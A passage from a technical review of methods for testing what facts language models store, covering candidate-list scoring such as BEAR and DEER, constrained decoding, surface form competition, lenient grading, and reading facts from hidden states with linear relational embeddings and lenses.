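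A control experiment gives better reason to trust the test. BioGPT has the same architecture as GPT-2 but was trained only on the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers. It scored 10.8%, and its large version scored 13.6%, while GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 XL scored 19.0% and 26.2%. If the scores came mostly from fluent English or from the length of the names, the BioGPT models should have done about as well as the GPT-2 models.

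The newest model in the ranking dates from early 2024, so the results are out of date, but the procedure has lasted longer. Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2025), in *LM-PUB-QUIZ*, turned it into a software library with a public leaderboard. The original version returned one overall score. The library also breaks results down by relation, individual fact and field of knowledge, and it can run the test repeatedly while a model is still training. The models they tested did best on geography and worst on the arts and films.

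Ploner and colleagues used this to measure forgetting. They trained BERT further on scientific abstracts, in rounds, and tested it on LAMA's facts with and without a candidate list. Before the extra training, it scored 31.3% without the list and 40.5% with it. After four rounds, the score had fallen by about 95% without the list and about 60% with it. After a fifth round, the model's top answers for Marie Curie's native language were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". These words are typical of abstracts, which means that much of the apparent forgetting was a change in writing style.

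The remaining 40% is not necessarily all knowledge. It comes to an accuracy of about 16%, which is well above a random guess but below the 22% that Petroni and colleagues' constant guess scored on LAMA. The same BERT model's score on *BEAR*, where a constant guess does no better than chance, fell the least of the three, so it is better evidence that many facts survived.

### What the comparisons cost

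Reading off a single-token answer without restricting the candidates takes one run of the model per subject. BEAR needs a run for each candidate for each subject, which comes to about 200,000 sentences for its 7,731 facts with a single template. Blank-filling models need one run for every token in each of those sentences. Testing BERT-base took four times as long as testing GPT-2, which is about the same size. BERT-base took around 16 minutes for the standard test on one graphics card and almost 4.5 hours for a larger version with 40,916 facts. OPT-6.7B took about 14 hours for the larger version on a faster card.

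These times are manageable because the candidate lists are short. Scoring would take too long for relations like "follows", which has about 1.7 million possible objects. If every entity in a database is both a subject and a candidate, doubling the number of entities quadruples the work.

### DEER: one vector for each candidate

In *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) avoid the multiplication with a method called DEER. The unembedding has vectors only for single tokens, so DEER makes a vector for a name of several tokens by running the model on the name.

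The first step turns each question into a vector. The prompt lists eight example triples and ends with an unfinished one, such as "(deer, hypernym,", where a hypernym is a broader term like "mammal". DEER keeps the final hidden state q, the same vector that the model would use to predict the next token. In the second step, the model reads each candidate's name and a short description of it, followed by a request for its meaning in one word, and DEER keeps that final hidden state as well. Call it e. The score of a candidate is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

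score(c) = (q · e_c) / (|q| × |e_c|)

If the model knows that a deer is a mammal, the word it is about to produce after the question should resemble the one it is about to produce for the candidate "mammal", so the two vectors should point in similar directions. Because the descriptions are part of the input, DEER can also distinguish entities with the same name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the American state, unlike scores based only on the name.

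DEER runs the model once per question and once per candidate, and comparing the resulting vectors takes very little compute. Jinno and colleagues tested it with the smallest GPT-2 on WN18RR, a collection of relations between English words. With 93,003 questions and about 41,000 candidates, BEAR would have to score 3.8 billion sentences, while DEER needs about 134,000 runs. The paper reports 16 minutes for DEER and 330 days for BEAR, the latter extrapolated from runs of up to 151 questions. Its printed times per question would instead give roughly 49 minutes and 295 days, which still makes DEER thousands of times faster.

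DEER also seems to remove the bias towards short names. On 500 questions from the same collection, Jinno and colleagues compared the length of the right answer with the rank it received from OPT-1.3B. Under BEAR's summed scores, longer answers tended to rank worse, with a correlation of 0.484 in the paper's text and 0.609 in its plot. Under DEER, the correlation was 0.005. This is the best evidence that summing penalizes long names, but it depends on long answers being no harder to know. Long names often belong to obscure things, and DEER includes descriptions of those things, which may explain some of the difference.

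It is less clear whether DEER measures the same knowledge. On single-token answers, its ranks agreed fairly well with LAMA's for a large enough model, with a correlation of 0.804 for OPT-6.7B against 0.496 for OPT-125M. The agreement doesn't keep growing with size, since Jinno and colleagues found a correlation of 0.763 for OPT-30B in an earlier, 2025 version of the paper. With OPT-6.7B, DEER ranked the right answer first for 9% of the questions, compared with 22% for LAMA's readout.

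Agreement with BEAR's scoring was lower, rising from 0.138 for OPT-125M to 0.642 for OPT-6.7B on the word relations. With OPT-6.7B, both methods put the right answer in the top ten for about half of the questions (51% for DEER, 52% for BEAR), though not always the same questions. Jinno and colleagues then compared the two methods on four relations from the *BEAR* dataset, also with OPT-6.7B, and the correlations were only 0.09, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.36. The first two are too weak to distinguish from no agreement. Each of these relations has 25 or 60 candidates, so scoring every sentence takes minutes and there is little reason to accept DEER's disagreements. DEER is still practical with 41,000 candidates, when scoring every sentence is not. But its descriptions can help the model infer a relation it never stored, as Jinno and colleagues acknowledge. A high rank under DEER is therefore weaker evidence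 of a stored fact than a high rank from a prompt that gives only the names.

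## Why free answers miss facts that a candidate list recovers

A free answer can fail to match the reference fact for at least five reasons, and a candidate list doesn't fix all of them. Sometimes the model never states the fact. Other times the model states it, but the grader, usually a program that checks whether two strings are identical, rejects the answer.

| Cause | Question | Free answer | What failed |
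|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation that isn't an answer | The capital of Australia is ___ | "the" | The output |
| Answer of the wrong type | X was born in ___ (a place) | a year | The output |
| Spelling the grader rejects | Who owns the Paris metro station Villiers? | "RATP Group", when the reference is "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)" | The grading |
| Another level of detail | Which country is Bruges in? | "Europe" | Depends on the question |
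| Probability split among names | Who barks? | "cat", ahead of "dog" and "puppy" | The output |

The first cause can become a grading failure if the model keeps writing, because an exact match rejects a whole sentence even when it contains the right name. For example, when asked who broadcast a television show, one model answered "The original broadcaster of 'Doom Patrol' is DC Universe and later HBO Max." This names the same service as the reference, "DC Universe (streaming service)", but the strings differ.

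If a model is asked where Bruges is and answers "Europe", the answer is true, so it's harsh to mark it wrong. But however a grader scores it, the answer doesn't show whether the model holds the triple (Bruges, country, Belgium). A list of candidate countries excludes "Europe" and makes the model choose a country.

*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives an example about barking in which a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "dog", 0.3 to "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat". The right animal gets 60% of the probability, but "cat" is the most probable single word, and even a lenient grader would mark it wrong. Limiting the choice to "dog" and "cat" doesn't help, because "cat" still has the higher probability.

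### Retrieval-Constrained Decoding

El Hamdani and colleagues hypothesized that many answers marked wrong are correct but use a different name from the answer key. They tested this by forcing the model to use the answer key's names. Each entity has one permitted name, taken from the title of its Wikipedia article, so "PSG" and "Paris SG" both become "Paris Saint-Germain". For each question, their method collects all the objects that the database records for the relation and arranges their permitted names in a trie, a tree in which each path from the root spells out one name, token by token.

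Suppose the candidate list contains Paris Saint-Germain, Paris FC and Inter Miami. At the first step, the model can produce only "Paris" or "Inter", because the method blocks every other token. After "Paris", it can continue only with "Saint" or "FC". When a name is complete, the model can either stop or produce a separator and begin another name, so one answer can list all of a footballer's teams. The method doesn't change the model's parameters.

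Unlike scoring every complete name, building a name this way can miss the most probable one. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30 at the first step and "Inter" 0.20. If it takes the most probable permitted token each time, it starts with "Paris". But if that 0.30 splits evenly between the two Paris clubs, each club's full name has a probability of at most 0.15, while "Inter Miami" has nearly 0.20 if "Miami" is almost certain to follow "Inter". The method's advantage is that it needs only one pass of generation per question, however long the list is.

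The main test set, YAGO-QA, has 19,137 questions covering 50 relations. It comes from YAGO, a cleaned-up version of Wikidata that leaves out about 28% of the triples because they break rules about which things can be related. El Hamdani and colleagues kept only entities with a Wikipedia page and checked that each fact was also in Wikidata. They added 12,200 questions from Kalo and Fichtel's KAMEL, which cover 122 more specialised relations. They left out dates and other literal values. They tested eleven models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Every prompt included solved examples and asked for only the answer.

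The scores below are F1, averaged over relations. The constant guess is the relation's most common object in triples outside the test.

| Model | YAGO-QA, free | YAGO-QA, constrained | KAMEL, free | KAMEL, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3 | 46.0 | 8.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 33.0 | 8.7 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 26.1 | 3.0 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.9 | 24.3 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
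| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 12.6 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Constant guess | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The constraint raised the score of all eleven models on both datasets. For the smallest models, though, the gain is not evidence of hidden facts, because some answers will be right by luck when every output must name a possible object. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.1 to 3.4 on KAMEL, the same score as the constant guess, and SmolLM2-135M stayed below the constant guess on both datasets.

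El Hamdani and colleagues also emphasise that Llama-3.1-8B with the constraint (33.0) matches the 70B model without it (32.3). This shows how much the readout matters, but it isn't evidence that the small model knows as much, since the 70B model leads by 13 points when both are constrained.

### How much of the gain is spelling

The paper's title and hypothesis are about surface forms, but the constraint also blocks filler words, explanations, and every name that isn't an object of the relation. El Hamdani and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these effects. They replaced each relation's list with a single trie of 3,643,601 names, covering the objects of all the relations. That trie fixes the spelling and blocks free text, but it lets the model answer a question about a capital with the name of a film.

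| What the model may answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Any text | 20.8 | 32.3 |
| Any of 3.6 million names | 29.1 | 35.8 |
| Only the relation's objects | 33.0 | 46.0 |

Restricting answers to names produced 8.3 of the 12.2 points gained by the 8B model, or about two thirds, but only 3.5 of the 13.7 points gained by the 70B model, or about a quarter. The rest of the 70B model's gain came from narrowing the names to objects of the right relation. So for the largest model, the hypothesis explains the smaller part of the gain on this dataset, and that part also includes answers wrapped in extra text, not just rival spellings.

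The split isn't exact, because the 3.6 million names include near neighbours of the right answer, such as a parent company or a more general term, and the shorter list may remove some of those too. The Washington Square Arch is a possible example. Asked what it is made of, the model answered "marble" freely and "Tuckahoe marble", the reference answer, when restricted to the list. The model may have learned the exact stone, or the list may have had few other entries containing "marble" and so supplied the detail.

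Another of the paper's examples fits neither explanation. For the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, the model's free answer was Punjabi, and its constrained answer was Hindi, which is correct. Punjabi is a language and is spelled correctly. If it had been on the list, the constraint should not have changed the answer, so the list probably had no entry beginning with "Punjabi". If so, the constraint recovered the fact by excluding a plausible wrong answer.

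Spelling and format may matter more on KAMEL, where El Hamdani and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with the large trie. Llama-3.1-70B scored zero on singers' voice types when answering freely and 45.3% with the constraint. A model that large almost certainly knows at least one singer's voice type, so the zero looks like a mismatch between the format of its answers and the format of the answer key.

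They also tried putting the candidate list in the prompt, which is the only option for models available only through a company's interface. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.5 this way and 33.0 with the constraint. The much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B scored 4.3, below its free score of 8.0. However, the three methods may not have answered the same questions. The comparison was supposed to cover only relations whose lists fit in the prompt, about 3,700 questions, but the Llama models' free and constrained scores match their scores on the full dataset to the decimal.

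### Surface form competition

A right answer can lose to a wrong one because its probability is divided among several names. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem. In its example, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America and gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the options are "U.S. of A." and "Canada", it gives "Canada" the higher probability. The order changes because people rarely write "U.S. of A.", so most of the right answer's probability goes to "United States" and "USA", which aren't on the list.

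Their correction divides each candidate's probability by the probability it has without the question:

score(c) = P(c | question) / P(c | ending of the prompt alone)

For the prompt "The bar closed because", the denominator uses just "because". For a column of capitals, it could use "The capital is". A high score means the question made this candidate much more likely than usual. All the rows in a column share the same denominators, so you only need to calculate them once.

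The probabilities in the next table are invented. They show how the correction can help and how it can hurt.

| Question | Candidate | With the question | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most populous nation in North America | U.S. of A. | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| | Canada | 0.050 | 0.020 | 2.5 |
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | 0.12 | 0.0006 | 200 |
| | Sydney | 0.18 | 0.002 | 90 |
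| Official language of Nigeria | English | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| | Hausa | 0.06 | 0.001 | 60 |

The correction makes up for the rarity of "U.S. of A." It also changes the answer from Sydney to Canberra, although neither city loses much probability to alternative names. Sydney had scored higher because people write about it more, so the correction also removes the effect of popularity. On the last question, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. English is the official language of Nigeria and of many other countries, so it is likely even without the question. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that the correction lowers the score of any candidate that answers many questions. Most of the right answers in a column like continent or official language are candidates of this kind.

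Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 multiple-choice test sets with GPT-2 and GPT-3. It scored highest or tied for highest on 62.5% to 86.7% of them, depending on the size of the model. On OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 33.2% with raw probabilities, 43.8% with probabilities averaged over tokens, and 58.0% with the correction. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 77.2% with averaging and 53.5% with the correction. They think the wrong options in HellaSwag are odd sentences, so dividing out how likely a sentence is on its own discards useful evidence. Raw probability did best on the easier half of a set of school science questions, where many right answers are stock phrases.

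Another experiment was designed to remove the competition entirely by reversing the order of the causes and effects in a dataset. It scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", instead of "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". Every option is then judged by the probability of the same string, so different wordings no longer compete. In one case, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the original log-probability from about −16 to about −20, but left the reversed one at about −12.

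Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw probabilities do badly, but their scores support this only weakly. Reversing the order, which removes competition, improved raw accuracy for four of the eight models, made no difference to one, and lowered it for three, including the largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%). The correction raised that model to 89.2%. Some of the reversed sentences may be less natural, as they note, but because the correction did better than removing competition, it probably also does something else, most likely removing the effect of popularity.

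The correction also seems to help less as models improve. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it always helped when the prompt didn't show the options, but usually lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models they tried, which do best when they can see the options. Qian and colleagues compared it with uncorrected scores and with scores divided by length in characters, measuring how clearly each method separated the best model from random guessing. The correction won 66% of its comparisons among 26 models of 2 billion parameters, but only 17% among three larger ones. They note that three models are too few for a firm conclusion. A widely used testing library includes the correction, though *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes it as nonstandard.

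Wiegreffe and colleagues saw gains on prompts that don't show the answer options, and questions about countries usually take this form, as in "The capital of Kenya is". The correction is worth trying on one-to-one relations like capital, but it is risky on many-to-one relations like continent.

### When competition cannot change the choice

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a simple way to check whether competition could have affected a particular answer. Add up the probabilities of all the candidates. Whatever remains is the most that unlisted names could have taken from them. Competition can't change the choice if

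1 − Σ P(c) < P(first) − P(second), summing over every candidate c

where "first" and "second" are the two most probable candidates. In their example, a person wants to get into water, and the model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining probability is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20. Even if all of the remaining 0.10 belonged to other words for a puddle, "puddle" would reach only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" still wins.

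The earlier invented example of Australia's capital fails this test. Model A gave the listed cities a total probability of 0.26, with Canberra at 0.14 and Sydney at 0.06. The 0.74 outside the list is larger than the 0.08 gap between the two cities, so other ways of naming Sydney could in principle change the result. Most of the 0.74 went to filler such as "the" and "a", which doesn't favour either city. Passing the test shows that competition didn't change the answer, but failing it doesn't show that any competition took place. The test has to use the original probabilities, because renormalising over the list makes the probability outside it zero and every answer passes.

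It also assumes that no candidate is the beginning of another. The probability of "Guinea" includes the probability of every continuation, such as "Guinea-Bissau", so a list with both countries counts the probability of "Guinea-Bissau" twice.

The obvious way to meet the condition is to move more probability onto the list. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this by putting the options and one or more solved examples in the prompt. They ran six models, including versions of GPT-3, on three multiple-choice tests. When the prompt labelled the options with letters, one example brought the total probability of the options close to 100% for every model. For models trained to follow instructions, two examples were enough to rule out competition in at least 95% of questions.

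Models that put more probability on the options were not always more accurate. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the rank correlation between the probability on the options and accuracy was −0.84 for both OPT-30B and a smaller GPT-3, two models trained only to predict the next word. Both scored best with the prompts that led them to put the least probability on the options. For the two strongest instruction-trained models, the correlations were 0.98 and 1.00.

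A separate breakdown suggests why the total probability a model gives to the answer options can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. With no solved examples, showing the options without the question raised their total probability on MMLU from about 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only 3 more points but raised accuracy by about 12. Seeing the options mostly shows a model what an answer looks like, while the question affects which option it prefers. A prompt that gets a model to name a city every time may therefore not improve its ranking of the cities, and may even make it worse.

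### Would a lenient grader do as well?

If the model already gave the right answer in words the grader didn't accept, we could fix the grader instead of changing how we get answers from the model. There is good evidence for this in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), where people judged 12 systems' answers to 301 general-knowledge questions. InstructGPT, answering from memory, scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human judgment. With 64 solved examples in the prompt, it scored 33.9% and 75.8%. The examples nearly tripled the exact-match score but raised the human score by only four points, so most of what the model learned from them was the answer format.

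People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Of these, 50.3% had the same meaning as the reference answer, such as "s-block" for "s block", and 15.0% differed from it in level of detail, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Another 20.6% answered questions with several acceptable answers, and 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers.

Lenient grading would probably help less in El Hamdani and colleagues' experiment, because their prompts already included examples and asked for a bare answer. They didn't run a lenient grader on the free answers, so nobody knows how many of the 13.7 points it would have recovered for the 70B model. It could recover much of the 3.5 that came from fixing names. The other 10.2 came from excluding objects of the wrong kind, and a grader can help there only if the excluded answer was true at another level of detail, which a year given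 as a birthplace is not.

Lenient graders also make mistakes. Language models used as graders accepted 70 to 72% of the 493 answers that exact match had wrongly rejected. But of the 86 InstructGPT answers that people had judged wrong, InstructGPT as a grader accepted 30, mostly long ones with invented details, and GPT-4 accepted 9. Newer graders would probably do better. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that string matching often rejects right answers but rarely accepts wrong ones, whereas a model's verdicts depended on the wording of its prompt and on extra text around the answer. An exact-match score is therefore low but can mostly be trusted as a minimum, while a lenient grader's score can be too high or too low.

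A grader that accepts similar strings may take the wrong answer over the right one. El Hamdani and colleagues note that "Paris" looks more like "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)" than "RATP Group" does. In their earlier study of legal questions, hand-written matching rules raised one model's score from 7.8% to 60.1%, but the rules took a lot of work and applied only to that field. An alias list takes less work, but it handles only different names for the same entity, which accounted for 9.3% of the rejected answers in Kamalloo and colleagues' sample. The share would likely be higher for triples, whose objects are mostly named entities.

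Accepting answers at several levels of detail helps only modestly by itself. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, added coarser answers to 12,452 Wikidata questions, so that a birthplace might be "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" or "England". Grading Google's PaLM 2 models against all the levels raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models nearly always gave a precise answer, even when it was wrong. When asked three times when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different full dates, all in 1958, the correct year. Each of those dates is a false answer, so the error is in the output, not the grading. When Yona and colleagues had the model sample several answers and then state only what they had in common, the gain from grading at all levels grew to nearly 20 points. They warn that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example,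 a model can say that someone with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia, and quite likely be right, without knowing anything else about them.

Aliases are more useful for reading out the model's answer than for grading it. Wiegreffe and colleagues define an answer free of competition as the entity whose names have the highest total probability. When "dog" and "puppy" are counted together, the right animal wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Nobody can list every way of expressing an answer, but Wikidata's aliases come close for countries, currencies and languages. The sum must skip any name that extends another one on the list, because the shorter name's probability already includes it. For example, the probability of "United States" includes the cases in which the model goes on to write "of America".

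## Reading facts from a model's hidden states

Adding up the probabilities of a country's aliases still relies on the model's final output scores. The answer is often present several layers earlier, in the hidden state at the subject's token, where researchers can read it. Reading it there can recover the correct fact even when the model's output is wrong.

### How the subject's hidden state fills with facts

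In Agarwal's overwriting experiments, the information about the country appeared first at the subject's token and later at the last token. Rohweder and colleagues summarize earlier findings on the steps in between. In the early and middle layers, the model adds many attributes to the hidden state at the subject's last token. These depend mostly on the subject's name and little on the rest of the prompt. Information about the relation moves separately to the prompt's last token. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, then brings the attribute that fits the relation to that token. In "The capital of France is", the state at "France" may contain Paris, French, the euro and Europe, and "capital" determines which of them reaches "is".

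Linear probes, classifiers that use only weighted sums of a model's internal numbers, give some evidence for this division of labour. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* tested whether probes could pick the relation from five options, using what attention had written just before the object. Accuracy was about 90% in four Llama and Qwen models, against 20% for chance. It fell to about 65% when the probes used only what attention had copied from the subject's last token, so much of the information about the relation comes from other words. These probes identify only the relation, though, and a relation-object table also needs the object.

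### The linear relational embedding

A model selects an attribute through many layers of non-linear computation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) showed in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that, for some relations, one matrix and one vector can reproduce the result.

Fix a prompt for one relation, such as "The capital of ___ is". Let F be everything the model does between the subject's hidden state s at some layer and the final hidden state at the last token. F is complicated, but near the hidden state s₁ of one particular country, a straight-line approximation works:

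F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁)

J₁ is the Jacobian of F at s₁, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the output changes with the j-th number of the input. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model in most of these experiments, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so J₁ has almost 17 million entries.

A Jacobian from one country reflects that country's peculiarities, so Hernandez and colleagues average over eight. For each one, they run the model on a prompt that contains the other seven as solved examples, which makes an answer of the right kind more likely, and compute the Jacobian there. Then:

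W = mean of J_i

b = mean of (F(s_i) − J_i s_i)

o ≈ βWs + b

The linear relational embedding (LRE) estimates the final hidden state o, which the unembedding turns into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To read the capital of another country, you need only that country's hidden state s, and the later layers don't have to run.

The number β corrects for the averaged Jacobian being too flat. Between two countries, the model's output changed about 4.2 times as much as W predicted for capitals, and between two athletes about 2.5 times as much for their sports. Hernandez and colleagues settled on β = 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J. Rohweder and colleagues rewrite the LRE in a form that shows what β does:

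βWs + b = mean of F(s_i) + β × mean of J_i(s − s_i)

(For this to hold, they also multiply the J_i s_i inside b by β, a term that Hernandez and colleagues leave unscaled.) The first term on the right is the average answer for the reference countries, so only the second term depends on the country being read. Suppose that "Paris" scores 8.0 and "Cairo" 7.0 in the average answer, and that for Egypt, with β = 1, the second term adds 0.8 to "Cairo" and subtracts 0.1 from "Paris". Then "Paris" wins by 7.9 to 7.8. With β = 3, "Cairo" wins by 9.4 to 7.7.

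### Faithfulness and accuracy

The usual score for an LRE is faithfulness, which is how often its top token matches the model's top token, whether or not that token is correct. Accuracy is how often the LRE's top token matches the reference fact. If the model's top token for the capital of Australia is "Sydney", an LRE that also returns "Sydney" is faithful but inaccurate.

Hernandez and colleagues test only facts that the model gets right, so accuracy and faithfulness are the same in their tests. Rohweder and colleagues score agreement with whatever the model answers. Both decode over the full vocabulary and compare only first tokens, so they can't distinguish answers that share a first token. If the LRE could return only capitals, it would be at least as faithful wherever the model's own answer is a capital. But where the model answers "the", the restricted LRE would count as unfaithful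 even if it returned the right city. A candidate list is therefore better for measuring accuracy than faithfulness.

Hernandez and colleagues tried 47 relations, including facts, word forms and common stereotypes. In almost half of them, the LRE matched GPT-J's answers for more than 60% of subjects. The match was 88% for capitals, 92% for largest cities and 58% for currencies, but only 7% for people's fathers and 6% for companies' chief executives. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, so a low score doesn't mean the model lacks the facts. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model can't encode the answer linearly at any single layer because there are so many possible names.

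A fact could also be readable from a hidden state even though the model never uses it. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the LRE. They took the hidden state for Miles Davis, who played the trumpet, calculated the change that should turn the answer into "guitar", and put the edited state back into the model. Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, with the best-performing layer chosen for each relation. For relations where the edits succeed, the model probably uses the information that the LRE reads.

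### The attribute lens

An LRE can be applied to a hidden state at any layer or token. The attribute lens applies the LRE for one relation across layers and tokens and shows a grid of the object tokens that score highest in the full vocabulary. For the text "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports and the lens for universities both show confident predictions at the name. Bradley, an American senator, had played basketball and studied at Princeton. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to each hidden state and shows predictions closer to the next word.

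Hernandez and colleagues used the lens to look for facts that the model was about to contradict. They took facts that GPT-J normally gets right and prompted it to answer falsely. One version stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and the other stated it once and added an instruction to repeat it exactly. Each version had 11,891 prompts. The table shows how often the true object ranked first or in the top three.

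| Prompt | Model's output, first | Lens, first | Model's output, top three | Lens, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat it | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

Typed querying on the output would hardly help with a prompt like this, because Oslo is also on the list of capitals and outscores London. The lens does better because it reads the hidden state at "England", where the attributes come mostly from the name. Using the list to remove top tokens that aren't capitals could improve the lens's results further.

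### Whether the map supplies the fact

A matrix with 17 million entries can easily store every capital in the world. In principle, a linear map on 4,096 numbers can send up to 4,096 linearly independent inputs to any outputs. So when an LRE returns the right capital, the fact might have come from the map rather than the hidden state.

Testing on new subjects rules out part of this. Hernandez and colleagues build W from eight countries and test it on the 16 others in their data, repeating this for 24 random choices of the eight. If Kenya isn't among the eight, W is built without it, and no other country has Nairobi as its capital. If the LRE then returns "Nairobi", the fact must come from the model, either from Kenya's hidden state or from the later layers, which W summarises.

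Two more results suggest that the hidden state itself contains the facts. The same method works much worse on the subject's input embedding, the vector that the model looks up before its first layer, so the name alone isn't enough. An LRE works about as well on a hidden state from a prompt that contains only the subject, so the prompt doesn't need to mention the relation.

The figures from 2026 need more care. Rohweder and colleagues report that on OLMo-3-7B an LRE agrees with the model 87.5% of the time for capitals and 7.5% for a person's father. The data has 24 countries. Eight served as solved examples and eight more as references for W. The scores cover all 24, so 87.5% is 21 countries, and 16 of the countries scored were also used to build the readout. (According to a note in the paper, the 87.5% is based on fewer than ten test items, but the 92% for largest cities, from the same set,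 is impossible with so few.) Rohweder and colleagues also chose the best of 36 combinations of layer and β on the same countries, and say the result is not a held-out estimate.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to one. It uses 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, and for which OLMo-3-7B gets both cities right. When the other 21 countries served as references for each one, the LRE returned 12 of the 22 capitals. With eight references drawn at random from outside the group, it averaged 10.7 over 500 draws. These countries are harder than most. Its 12 correct answers included seven of the nine countries that were already in the data but only five of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which are rarer in text.

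A list of national capitals would exclude some of the LRE's wrong answers, such as the country's own name for Kazakhstan or a well-known city, Geneva, for Switzerland. It would not exclude "Paris", which the LRE returned for Ivory Coast and Morocco. We don't know how much the list would improve accuracy, because whether the right capital ranked next in these cases isn't reported.

Rohweder and colleagues also tested the map's constant b on its own. It returned none of the 22 capitals, so it doesn't supply the facts. It did return the right sport for six of 24 athletes and the right playing position for seven, because a constant answer can often be right when many subjects share an object. In GPT-J, setting β to 0 leaves only the constant, which still matched the model 17% of the time on average over the 47 relations, compared with 59% at β = 2.25.

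Next they replaced the capital map's βWs with the same term from the map for largest cities. The mixture still returned 12 capitals, 11 of which the original map had also returned. With a term from the currency prompt, it returned only six. Ws seems to carry mostly information about the country, including several of its cities, while b shifts the scores towards answers that fit the relation. In effect, b partly serves as a candidate list.

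Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, compared the full LRE with Ws alone on pairs not used to build each map, again over the full vocabulary. On 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, the LRE matched GPT-J 95% of the time and Ws alone 90%. On the other relations, which included world facts, the figures were 61% and 40%. When they asked Llama-7B for the colours of things in several languages, the LRE scored 70%, Ws alone 19%, and adding b to the unchanged hidden state 45%. The constant b matters more for colours, where it can favour colour words whatever the object is. Choosing from a list of colours might make up for some of what Ws lacks.

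### Reading a subject without naming the relation

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over many varied texts and positions instead of eight examples of one relation. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) explain in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that multiplying a hidden state by that average and scoring the result over the whole vocabulary shows which words the model is ready to output, now or later in the text.

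Rohweder and colleagues narrowed this to one type of subject at a time. Their entity lens for countries puts reference countries in the prompt "___ is known for", averages the Jacobians, and multiplies a new country's hidden state by the result. One version first subtracts each reference country's state from the new country's, leaving only what sets the new country apart. The lens requires no relation, objects or known pairs, and it uses the same layer throughout. For Russia, the output would ideally include words like "Kremlin".

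They then measured how high the lens ranked the model's own answer to each relation's question in its full vocabulary. Over 28 relations, these ranks predicted the LRE's faithfulness well (rank correlation 0.74). "Subjects per object" below is the average number of subjects that share an answer.

| Relation | Subjects per object | LRE on GPT-J (%) | LRE on OLMo-3-7B (%) | Typical rank of the answer in the entity lens |
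|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's country | 1.3 | 44 | 89 | 3 |
| Country's capital | 1.0 | 88 | 88 | 7 |
| Country's language | 1.7 | 88 | 100 | 17 |
| Landmark's continent | 189.4 | 56 | 92 | 270 |
| Country's currency | 1.3 | 58 | 40 | 31,000 |
| Person's university | 1.3 | 64 | 59 | 24,000 |
| Person's father | 1.0 | 7 | 7 | 5,100 |
| Company's chief executive | 1.0 | 6 | 5 | 32,000 |

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that whether an LRE works depends largely on how strongly the model associates the subject with the answer, and less on the relation. Text generated by the model partly supports this conclusion. They had the model continue two neutral prompts about each subject and counted how often the correct object appeared. Over 14 relations, the objects that the model mentioned more often also appeared more often in the lens's top five, with a correlation of 0.57.

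The correlation of 0.74 is somewhat fragile. It was 0.42 before Rohweder and colleagues corrected the two relations about years, where the LRE and the model had both predicted a space. In six other models, the same version of the lens gave correlations between 0.43 and 0.69. For Qwen3 8B, one of these models, the correlation was 0.34 with the original prompt and 0.66 after they added a line break at the start, while the plain logit lens gave 0.79. How often the objects occur in OLMo's training text also predicts faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.57.

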